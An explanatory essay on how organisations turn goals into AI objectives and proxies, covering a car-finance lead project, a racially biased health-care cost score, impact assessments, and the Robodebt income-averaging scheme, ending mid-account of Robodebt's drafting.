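# Questioning an AI System's Objectives Before It Is Built: Data Review, Impact Assessment and the Role of Ethics and Human-Rights Experts

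## How a goal becomes an objective, and what an impact assessment is

Organisations build artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pursue goals. A hospital wants healthier patients, a welfare agency wants to pay people the right amount, and a lender wants its loans repaid. A computer cannot work on a goal in that form, so someone has to turn it into an objective, the precise thing the system will predict, score or optimise. Every objective rests on assumptions. Some are technical, such as the assumption that the data in a database column match its heading. Others are moral or legal, such as the assumption that the organisation may pursue the goal at all. If one of them is false, the system may harm people or do nothing useful, even if the engineers do their work well.

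The time to question these assumptions is the scoping stage, before design begins, when an organisation works out what the problem, goal and alternatives are and what data is available. The usual ways to question them are a review of the data sources, an impact assessment, and early advice from people who know ethics, human-rights law or the subject in hand. Affected people, those about whom or for whom the system will produce outputs, can also contribute, even if they will never use it. Most of the research concerns predictive models, which estimate something unknown about a person from past records, but a chatbot trained to win its users' approval also has an objective.

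### From goal to use

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer whose goal is to hire good sales staff. The problem statement might be that recruiters cannot tell which applicants will do well. "Good" is hard to measure, so the objective becomes ranking applicants by something easy to count, the sales they will probably make. The data are past employees' files. The target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, is sales per employee, and the label is its value in each file. The use is whatever recruiters then do with the ranking.

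By this point the employer has assumed that the problem is real and that prediction suits it. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) would have a team start by asking whether any part of the decision can become a prediction problem with the data at hand. Sometimes a different remedy fits better. American courts use models to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial, but in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out that a court could also send text reminders or pay for transport and childcare. Some outcomes are also hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used survey data from a large study of children and their families to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades. In *Bridging Prediction and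 Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report that machine learning did about as well as simple benchmarks using a few well-chosen variables.

Sales figures are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can measure directly, and the employer assumes that the proxy tracks the goal. Hospitals have used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for health need, and courts use re-arrest as a proxy for crime, but a proxy can differ greatly from what it stands for. Coston and colleagues suggest a test in which team members imagine an oracle who can answer any question about the future, and write down the question they would ask it. A child-protection agency would ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Its database might record only whether somebody telephones the hotline about the child again. Someone may call about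 a child who is unharmed, and harm may go unreported. The team then says for which groups of people the oracle's answer and the database record are likely to differ.

Even a sensible proxy can be badly recorded, so using one also assumes that the data measure what people take them to measure. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrants whose credit histories understate their reliability because they borrowed and repaid informally, outside the banks. Records can also be incomplete, since a lender learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted. Testing the model will not necessarily expose these faults, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Passi and Barocas explain that the accuracy figure then measures how well the model predicts the label, which may itself be wrong.

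The next assumption is that a better prediction leads to a better decision, an idea that *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) describes as pervasive. Let *Y*(1) be a student's outcome with extra counselling and *Y*(0) the outcome without it. A school with few counsellors wants to find the students for whom the difference, *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), is largest. A dropout-risk score instead estimates roughly how badly a student will do if nothing changes, and the student at greatest risk may be one whom counselling cannot help. No record holds both outcomes for the same student, so estimating the difference takes an experiment or strong causal assumptions. Liu and colleagues compare two studies. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, while an observational study of Wisconsin's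 early-warning scores for school pupils suggested weak effects or none. The two programmes differ in so many ways that the contrast proves little about prediction as such, but it does show that a school cannot infer the benefit from the accuracy of the score.

Finally, the goal itself has to be lawful and legitimate. Passi and Barocas describe how American universities use predictions to decide whom to offer financial aid. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one poor student's tuition, split it among four richer applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere, and collect an extra $240,000 in fees over four years. Even if the predictions are accurate, someone who thinks aid should go to those who need it will object. Mitchell and colleagues observe that no mathematical definition of fairness will make a model acceptable to a person who rejects its goal.

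### A project to find better car-finance leads

Passi and Barocas watched a team make these choices. One of the two worked from June to November 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector, and conducted more than fifty interviews there. A subsidiary, "CarCorp", collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car, and sold these leads to car dealers who might arrange a loan.

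The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them, but nobody was sure what quality meant. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different rules for approving loans, the objective became to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan for them. The natural target variable was the dealers' past decisions.

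CarCorp had hardly any records of dealers' approvals. It handled close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, because they gained little by doing so. The data scientists judged matching impossible without those records and asked the business team to start collecting them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the existing database. Dealers gave credit scores a lot of weight, and CarCorp had rough scores for about a tenth of its leads, so perhaps a model could estimate the rest. These scores came as ranges, some of them self-reported, because American law kept CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. Suppliers also divided the ranges differently, so one might use 476–525 and another 451–500. The analysts then proposed a simpler split at 500, because market research and some word of mouth suggested that a score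 above 500 made approval much more likely. The team set out to classify people as above or below that score.

This failed as well. Too many leads fell between 476 and 525, on either side of the dividing line, and in that range the models did at best slightly better than a coin flip. Adding free tax statistics by postcode did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would be useful without buying it first, and they decided against it. Two months later the company halted the project.

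By the end, a credit score was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for whether a person could get finance, which was a proxy for the quality of a lead. Each substitution made sense given what was in the database, but each took the objective further from what the dealers wanted. The substitutions also changed how the staff saw the problem. CarCorp had set out to learn which leads were good, but a business analyst explained the failure as a problem of predicting credit scores, saying that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that no dataset captures. That may well be why scores near 500 are hard to predict.

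The substitution would also have affected borrowers. Under the matching objective, nearly everyone would have had some chance of reaching a dealer, but the model would have followed the dealers' existing preferences, including their prejudices. Under the 500-point objective, people scoring below 500 might never have reached a dealer, while some of those above it might have reached dealers who had not lent to people like them before. Which objective is fairer depends on whether widening access to loans matters more than correcting dealers' biases. The staff settled this moral question without debating it, because they chose the objective based on data, cost and convenience.

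Passi and Barocas therefore argue that fairness depends largely on how a team formulates its problem. A target variable may be unevenly distributed across social groups, or less accurately recorded or harder to predict for some of them, so the choice of target strongly influences who bears the errors. A check that begins with the finished model leaves that choice unexamined. Their evidence comes from one project in one company, which they chose because the shifts were so visible there, though they saw similar ones in other projects. CarCorp never had a working model, so the effects on borrowers are inferred rather than measured.

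### How other teams choose a target

Later interviews suggest that CarCorp was not unusual. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care in late 2023 about how they had chosen target variables. The interviewees weighed validity (whether the target captures the intended concept) against predictive performance, simplicity, cost, and how easily the definition would carry over to another institution. One would go ahead only if a model scored at least 0.7 on a common measure of how well it ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Validity had no such cut-off, and several interviewees compromised on it to meet other criteria. One researcher, predicting complications of diabetes, found heart disease too hard to predict and switched to kidney function, which was closely tied to the biomarkers already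 in the model. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

In the same interviews, a health-care data scientist described a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests with good accuracy. The data scientist then realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, whereas the model was meant for everyone who came to the clinic. The team found no way round this, so the data scientist dropped the project. No accuracy score would have revealed the flaw. The case shows that catching such flaws requires someone to ask how each record came to exist. The interviews covered only fifteen people, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks, so they cannot show how often teams catch them.

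Little formal guidance exists for any of this. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026) finds that a single business problem, such as keeping customers from leaving, allows several machine-learning formulations, and that practitioners choose among them using expertise rather than a systematic method. Researchers disagree about how to improve this. Liu and colleagues want teams to formulate the problem with the people who have a stake in it before looking at any data. Guerdan and colleagues doubt that top-down planning suits people who must make do with the records they have, and would rather support their improvising than replace it. A team can combine these approaches by writing down its oracle question first, then improvising with the data and noting how far each new target has moved from the original question, which would have taken CarCorp's staff only a page.

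### What an impact assessment is

An impact assessment is a structured, documented iniquiry into how a system could affect people, done to inform a decision about it. Assessors describe the system and its purpose, identify whom it could affect, judge how likely and how severe the possible harms are, and propose changes. The practice is older than AI and has a long history in environmental protection and privacy. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law write in *Mandating Human Rights Impacts Assessments in the AI Act* that one purpose is to make developers ask what outcomes they hope to achieve, which is close to questioning the objective. It is less clear whether an assessment can end in a refusal, which matters because assessors who may only propose adjustments cannot stop a project whose goal is wrong. Nonnecke and Dawson (2022), in *Human rights impact assessments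 for AI*, write that the aim is ultimately to find technical adjustments that reduce risks to an acceptable level, but they also want assessments to be able to end a project. Coston and colleagues worry about checklists that only record whether a team has completed every step before release, because these treat release as the default.

Three types of assessment are in common use, and they differ in where the assessors begin. A data-protection impact assessment begins with personal data. European law requires one when processing such data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Nonnecke and Dawson object that it can miss dangerous systems that use no personal data, such as software controlling a power grid, and that its focus on individuals leaves little room for harm to groups. An algorithmic impact assessment begins with the automated system, whatever data it uses.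 The term has no settled definition, and the harms considered may include those to health, safety, income and, in some versions, human rights. A human-rights impact assessment begins with human-rights law, from which the assessors take their list of possible harms and their tests of justification. Companies carried out these assessments for projects such as a mine in Eritrea before anyone adapted the method to AI. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) discusses the assessment that the European Union's AI Act now requires of certain organisations, and cautions that the traditional version cannot be applied unchanged. At CarCorp, data-protection assessors would have closely examined the trade in people's credit details, and human-rights assessors would have asked whether the 500-point line shut out some ethnic groups more than others.

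An ethicist reasons about values and the trade-offs between them, including choices the law leaves open, such as whether CarCorp should have put access to loans ahead of correcting dealers' biases. A human-rights specialist works from legal standards. When a system interferes with a right that allows limits, such as privacy, the specialist asks whether a clear law permits the interference (legality), whether it serves a legitimate aim that no milder measure would achieve (necessity), and whether the benefit justifies the harm (proportionality). Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no limits. Mantelero argues that published AI ethics principles proved too vague to guide developers and left companies wide room to fit them to their business interests. Nonnecke and Dawson add that decades of treaties and case law have given human-rights terms a more settled meaning. These are good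 objections to lists of principles but weaker ones to ethical reasoning, which is needed to judge proportionality. Neither adviser can replace a subject expert. In Guerdan and colleagues' interviews, veterinarians and former teachers helped find the wrong labels by going through individual cases.

### Why timing matters

By the time of a late review, the organisation has already paid for the data, trained the model and promised results, and the cheap remedies are gone. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites a growing body of research in which fixing ethical problems after training and deployment proved infeasible or even impossible, partly because some of the problems lay in how the task had been formulated and required a different system. But a team that reviews early does not yet know what the system will be able to do or what mistakes it will make. CarCorp's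 data scientist faced a small version of this difficulty with the Experian data. David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his work on the control of technology: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he did not think the dilemma insurmountable.

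One response is to act on incomplete information, which *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends to regulators because the consequences of waiting can be far worse. Design teams can do something similar with the method in *AI Mismatches* (2025), which compares, before development, the performance a task requires with what a model can realistically deliver. The method is not meant to capture harm from misuse or unintended breaches of privacy. Jung and colleagues had professionals sort early AI concepts by risk and benefit, and found them willing to raise ethical concerns at that point. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether the systems the professionals favoured would turn out better.

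Another response is to assess more than once. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law propose starting when a system is still an idea and continuing after it is in use. Some of the five assumptions can be checked earlier than others because they need different evidence. People can debate whether a goal is legitimate, and ask the oracle question about a proxy, before anyone writes code. Checking the data requires access to the records and to someone who knows how they were produced. Whether predictions improve decisions is the hardest to establish in advance, and usually requires a trial with real decision-makers, small enough that stopping is still a realistic option for the organisation.

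## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of need

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited, and health systems use commercial software to score patients and help decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, the input data and the later medical records for one widely used product. Outside researchers rarely get all three, and having them allowed the team to trace a large racial bias to one decision, the choice of target variable.

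### Equal scores, unequal illness

The team studied insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Each year the software calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

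The score's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, so the researchers checked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. If *R* is the score and *H* is the patient's health in the year the score covers, an unbiased score would satisfy E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White]. They measured *H* mainly by the number of active chronic conditions in the patient's records.

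At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and less well controlled diabetes. The difference in diabetes control alone corresponds to a difference of about 30% in the overall death rate.

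When the researchers repeated the comparison with cost in place of health, the bias almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients had medical costs of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The software was built to predict total medical spending, and its predictions were about right for both groups.

Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients', or $1,144 less when the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses. Less of the money went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work, and that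 distrust and doctors' prejudices also reduce the care Black patients receive. They could not separate these causes with the data they had.

Comparing average costs or scores by race would not have revealed the problem. Black patients in the sample were considerably sicker than White patients, so on average they cost more ($8,442 against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores.

### How an accurate prediction missed the goal

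Suppose two patients, Alice and Beth, have equally severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Each has a need of 10 on an imaginary scale, and full treatment costs $1,200 a year per point. Alice lives near her clinic and gets all the care she needs, so her annual bill is $12,000. Beth has no car and cannot easily leave work, so she gets 60% of the care she needs and her annual bill is $7,200.

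A perfect model of cost predicts exactly those two figures. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, Alice gets a place and Beth does not. Alice would qualify with a need of 8.3, but Beth would have to reach 13.9, so she has to be two-thirds sicker to get the same help. The model would still score perfectly on a test of its accuracy, because it predicts cost without error.

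Leaving race out of the inputs does not help, because last year's bills already reflect who had trouble getting care, but leaving out some other inputs can. A model given only Alice's and Beth's diagnoses could not tell them apart, so it would predict the average, $9,600, for both and rank them equally. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisits the care-management case with data that Obermeyer's team released, and finds that if developers have only a proxy to train on, excluding some predictors can make the score both fairer and better at identifying sick patients. Extra predictors can make a model better at reproducing the flaws in its label, although developers usually assume that more information improves a model.

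This kind of failure is called label-choice bias. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health-care organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) contrast it with the bias in pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. Oximeters estimate the right quantity but are inaccurate for Black patients, probably because developers calibrated them mostly on White patients. More varied data can fix that problem, but no amount of extra data would have fixed the cost score, because it predicted cost instead of need. The playbook's team worked with dozens of organisations and found label-choice bias far more common than the kind seen in oximeters.

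### Three target variables compared

To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the hospital's data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. For each model, the researchers calculated how much of the hospital's total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for.

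| Target variable | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model best predicts the outcome it was trained on, but the other two predict it almost as well, so a developer looking only at predictive performance could have defended any of the three. But training on chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group.

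The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance. The increase therefore measures how large the disparity was, and the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

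The doctors who reviewed the referrals corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random among those with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. An organisation that relies on human review to catch a badly chosen target should probably expect similarly modest results.

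### What the manufacturer did

After completing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the original label had caused most of the bias. The evidence is limited to better rankings on past data, though. The study ends with a plan to include the improvements in a future version and does not report any effect on patients.

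The researchers did not name the product, but regulators soon identified it. In October 2019, New York officials told Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study's claims, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that UnitedHealth defended its product.

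### Comparing the ideal target with the actual one

The Obermeyer and colleagues playbook turns the case into a procedure that any organisation can follow. It was written mainly for software already in use, but a team can carry out most of it at the scoping stage:

1. Write down the ideal target, the thing the decision-maker would most like to know. In this case it is a patient's need for care that extra help could meet. The oracle question from the previous section is one way to find it.
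2. Write down the actual target, which is the model's target variable. This can take some digging. In the playbook's illustration, the staff who use a "risk engine" cannot say what it predicts, and the answer turns up in the developer's promotional material.
3. List the people whom the two targets would rank differently, and why. Anyone who is ill but gets little treatment belongs on this list.
4. Measure the difference by group. Sort patients by score, divide them into bands, and plot the average of the ideal target in each band separately for each group. If the lines diverge, people with equal scores have unequal needs.

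A team can compare the proposed label with other measures of need before any model has produced scores. The $1,801 gap came from comparing costs with chronic conditions in existing records, split by race, so the hospital or the manufacturer could have found it without training a model. If an organisation does not record race, the playbook suggests estimating it from surnames and addresses, which works for comparing groups but is unreliable for individuals.

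The ideal target is usually missing from the database as well, so the fourth step needs substitute measures. The playbook recommends using several, because they are unlikely to share all the same flaws. In the care-management study, chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood tests all led to broadly the same conclusion, which is more convincing than a result from any one of them.

Two newer methods automate parts of this. The first, from Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, estimates how much data a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each group's records. If the estimates differ between the Black and White patients a label marks as high-risk, the label is probably selecting different kinds of people. They tried the three labels from the care-management study on 1,024 patients, 3%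 of the available data. The estimates for the two groups clearly differed with total cost but did not differ significantly with chronic conditions. A team could therefore screen its labels on a small sample before building a full model. However, the method can only compare the labels it is given, and in this test the right answer was already known.

Coston (2026) offers a check for a finished model in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Developers name an outcome that the model should not be predicting and one or more acceptable outcomes. The model passes only if its expected error after calibration, E[*L*], is larger for the unwanted outcome than for every acceptable one. A hospital could name high spending as the unwanted outcome, and several chronic conditions or poor blood results as acceptable ones. A model that fails has not necessarily learned the wrong thing,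 since the test can miss a real difference. But Coston argues that developers should respond to a failure by revisiting how they formulated the problem instead of making a statistical adjustment.

### What clinical and health-equity knowledge adds

An accuracy check cannot expose a wrong label, so someone has to know how the label was produced. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. A specialist in health inequality could have completed the third step of the test from memory, but a data scientist looking at a clean column of costs would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

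Clinicians can also define the ideal target. The playbook's team worked with an emergency department that used the Emergency Severity Index, a common method for deciding which patients to see first. The index depends partly on a patient's expected use of resources, which varies with race and insurance. Emergency doctors and experienced nurses listed the serious conditions they would not want to miss, and data scientists helped translate the list into diagnoses and test results in the hospital's records. Measured against this list, the index was much better at identifying critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

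The same clinicians knew which mistakes mattered. In an emergency department, checking someone who turns out to be fine takes little time, so the worst error is to make a critically ill person wait. A care-management programme has few places, and giving one to a person who does not need it takes it from someone who does. The two tools therefore need different tests, and an engineer could not learn this from the data.

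Other examples in the playbook require similar knowledge. A clinic that predicts missed appointments may want to find patients who choose not to come, but its records also include those who could not get there. A model trained on radiologists' grades of knee X-rays learns to find the damage radiologists recognise, but radiologists overlook some causes of pain that affect underserved groups.

Some recent guidance assigns this work to particular people. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a design-stage question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. This is a good question, but a team without the relevant knowledge could honestly have answered yes for the cost score. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) retrospectively applies a stricter procedure to the case. Under it, the developer and the health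 system would have jointly examined what the target measures and for whom, before deployment and under independent audit. The health system would also have kept checking who enrolled, because even a fair list can lead to unequal enrolment if some patients distrust the programme or speak another language.

### Is need any easier to define?

One objection to replacing cost is that need is hard to measure too, so any replacement is another proxy. A chronic condition appears in the records only after the patient sees a doctor, so a count of chronic conditions will miss some of the people with the worst access to care. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses. Compared with a measure that also included blood tests, the model understated the risk for every racial group, and most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The playbook's team concede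 that none of their own measures is free of bias.

This objection is a good reason to be cautious about any replacement, but it does little to justify keeping the cost label. Some proxies reflect need much better than others, as the comparison of three labels shows. And if Black patients are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, the true gap in health at equal scores is probably wider than the 26.3% the study reported.

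A team can sometimes correct for the missing diagnoses. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes a model of diabetes risk that allows for uninsured people's poorer access to diagnosis and predicted the disease better than ordinary regression trained on the diagnoses. The method requires outside knowledge of how access affects diagnosis. A team can also collect better data. One organisation in the playbook wanted to find people with poorly controlled blood sugar, but many of its patients had never been tested for it. It trained a model only on tested patients, used it to find untested patients at high risk, and planned to send them home testing kits. In early results, these high-risk patients were disproportionately people of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods.

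The other main objection is that cost may have been the right target. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some developers want to find expensive patients in order to reduce spending, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the programme's purpose. For an insurer with this goal, switching the target to chronic conditions would make the score less useful, because the top group would account for 12.1% of total costs instead of 16.5%.

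Even so, total cost is a doubtful choice for such an insurer. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home, so it saves little on patients whose care is expensive but unavoidable. Avoidable cost fits the insurer's goal better, and in the experiment it also raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%. If an organisation still prefers total cost, it should say openly that the score ranks patients by expense, rather than calling it a measure of health need. Doctors would then know what the score measures, and others could argue about whether medical help should go to the patients who cost the most.

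### From need to benefit

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost still relies on the assumption that the sickest patients gain the most from extra help. This may be false, as with the school counselling described earlier. An unconscious patient on a ventilator will have enormous bills, but a care coordinator can do little for them yet. A few phone calls may be enough to help someone who has just started insulin and cannot get a prescription approved.

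*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) tested a different target among 9,266 high-risk adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In September 2024, some clinics began ranking patients by how much care management would probably reduce their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while others continued to rank them by the predicted risk itself. When the researchers applied both rankings to the same patients, the top thirds had only 20.4% of patients in common. Two doctors who reviewed the lists found that the new ranking favoured people with more recent diagnoses, insurance problems and new social difficulties, such as running short of food.

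Over the next four months, patients at the clinics using the new ranking made 92.4 fewer emergency and hospital visits per 1,000 member-months than the expected 187.5 (one member-month is one person enrolled for one month). Halving visits by reordering a contact list would be remarkable, especially as staff engaged only about 31% of the patients. The health system and the care-management company, Waymark, chose which clinics would switch, so other differences between the clinics may have contributed. All but one of the researchers work for Waymark and could profit from the algorithm. The finding that the lists overlap little is better supported than the effect on visits, which needs a randomised trial. The new target also counts only hospital and emergency visits, and savings on those visits pay for Waymark's service, so it would miss any improvement in a patient's life that didn't change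 their hospital use.

American law now addresses tools like these directly. A 2024 federal rule prohibits health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. The prohibition took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). In October 2025 a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the others remain in force. The American College of Radiology says it is uncertain how strictly the government will enforce the rule, because the health department has reorganised, changed its priorities and removed some of its online guidance.

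## Robodebt: annual tax data used to calculate fortnightly income

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Journalists called the scheme Robodebt. The automated system followed fixed rules without machine learning, so it had no training data or target variable. But like the care-management score, it used a number already in a database, annual pay, in place of the one that mattered, fortnightly pay.

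Robodebt also left an unusually full record of how officials settled on that substitution. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses for its *Report* (2023). *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved, describes the early drafting in detail, in places email by email.

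### How averaging produced false debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn in each fortnight, so that help arrives when income is low. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits agency. The tax office, however, holds the total that each employer paid the person over a period of employment. Employers could state this period loosely, and many gave the whole financial year, from July to June.

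Robodebt's software compared the two records and, if they differed, sent the person a letter telling them to go online and explain. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or just agreed that the annual total was right, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the employer's period. It then recalculated each fortnight's benefit as if the person had earned the average. Any benefit they had received above the recalculated amount became a debt, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

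Suppose Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, $26,000 in all, and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that recipients can earn $100 a fortnight before the benefit falls, and lose 50 cents of it for every further dollar. Mia's employer gave the whole financial year as her period of employment, so the software spreads $26,000 over 26 fortnights and gets $1,000 for each. At that income her benefit would be $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50. She therefore appears to have been overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights, which makes a debt of $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty, although she actually owes nothing.

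If *B*(*y*) is the benefit payable on a fortnightly income of *y*, the true debt is the sum of *B*(reported income) − *B*(actual income) over the fortnights a person spent on benefits, which is zero for anyone who reported correctly. Robodebt used average income instead of actual income, and the two are equal only for someone whose pay was even throughout the period the employer entered. Mia's false debt would have disappeared if her employer had entered July to December, but accurate dates do not help people with irregular hours. Under the same rules, a casual worker who earns $1,600 one fortnight and $400 the next should get $350 in the second. Averaging gives an income of $1,000 for both, so $300 of that payment looks like a debt.

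Uneven earnings are common among people on benefits. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, singles out students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Averaging was also the normal outcome. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts calculated by averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

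### How the proposal reached cabinet

Two departments shared responsibility for benefits. The Department of Human Services (the payments department) ran Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services (the policy department) looked after the rules and legislation.

The payments department began working on the idea in early 2014, under a government that had made cutting debt a priority. Staff had found 866,857 mismatches between tax and benefit records over three financial years, but could check only 20,000 to 30,000 a year because each check meant contacting the recipient and often the employer. Officials saw the rest as a backlog of debts they could clear by averaging, without these checks. As the Royal Commission pointed out, a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed the most suspicious files, so they had probably found most of the money. Officials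 nevertheless put the gross savings at $1.2 billion by January 2015.

The first warning came from inside the payments department in July 2014, when one of its lawyers was concerned about the accuracy of the debts. The legal team suggested that letters mention a possible debt without naming an amount. Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, told colleagues that this would appear to defeat the purpose. By December, staff had also calculated that averaging increased debts by 13%, whereas a method that only made collection faster would have left the amounts roughly unchanged.

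David Mason, who worked on means testing in the policy department, advised colleagues on 7 November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law and could produce incorrect debts. He could not see how the government would defend those debts in court. On 18 December a department lawyer added that such debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed these opinions to the payments department before Christmas. A policy official later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the proposal had been bad enough to make him want to swear. A colleague thought it laughable, but neither of them said so to the payments department, whose officials seem to have taken the silence as encouragement.

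Staff recorded on a checklist attached to their draft proposal that they had assessed the legal risk and that no legislation was necessary. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had consulted a lawyer about the proposal.

At the end of December 2014 the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, asked for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending, and work sped up. On 8 January 2015 Ryman asked his department's lawyers three questions about sending notices online and applying the results automatically. He did not ask whether averaging was lawful, and the lawyers answered only what he had asked. On 20 January the policy department finally objected in writing. Ryman drafted a reply and asked two colleagues, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One replied that she did not think so. The next day another colleague drafted the question of whether averaging was lawful, and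 Ryman told her to hold it.

That same day Andrew Whitecross, from the policy department, spoke by phone with Mark Withnell, a general manager in the payments department. Whitecross explained that averaging could at most flag possible discrepancies, and only for people who had been on benefits for the whole period of the tax record. Staff would still need other evidence before raising a debt. According to Whitecross, Withnell did not dispute this. He replied that the department lacked the staff to collect such evidence and would not reach $1.2 billion if it excluded the doubtful cases. Later that afternoon Withnell sent his superior a new description of the proposal, from which he had removed every mention of averaging and of a need for new legislation.

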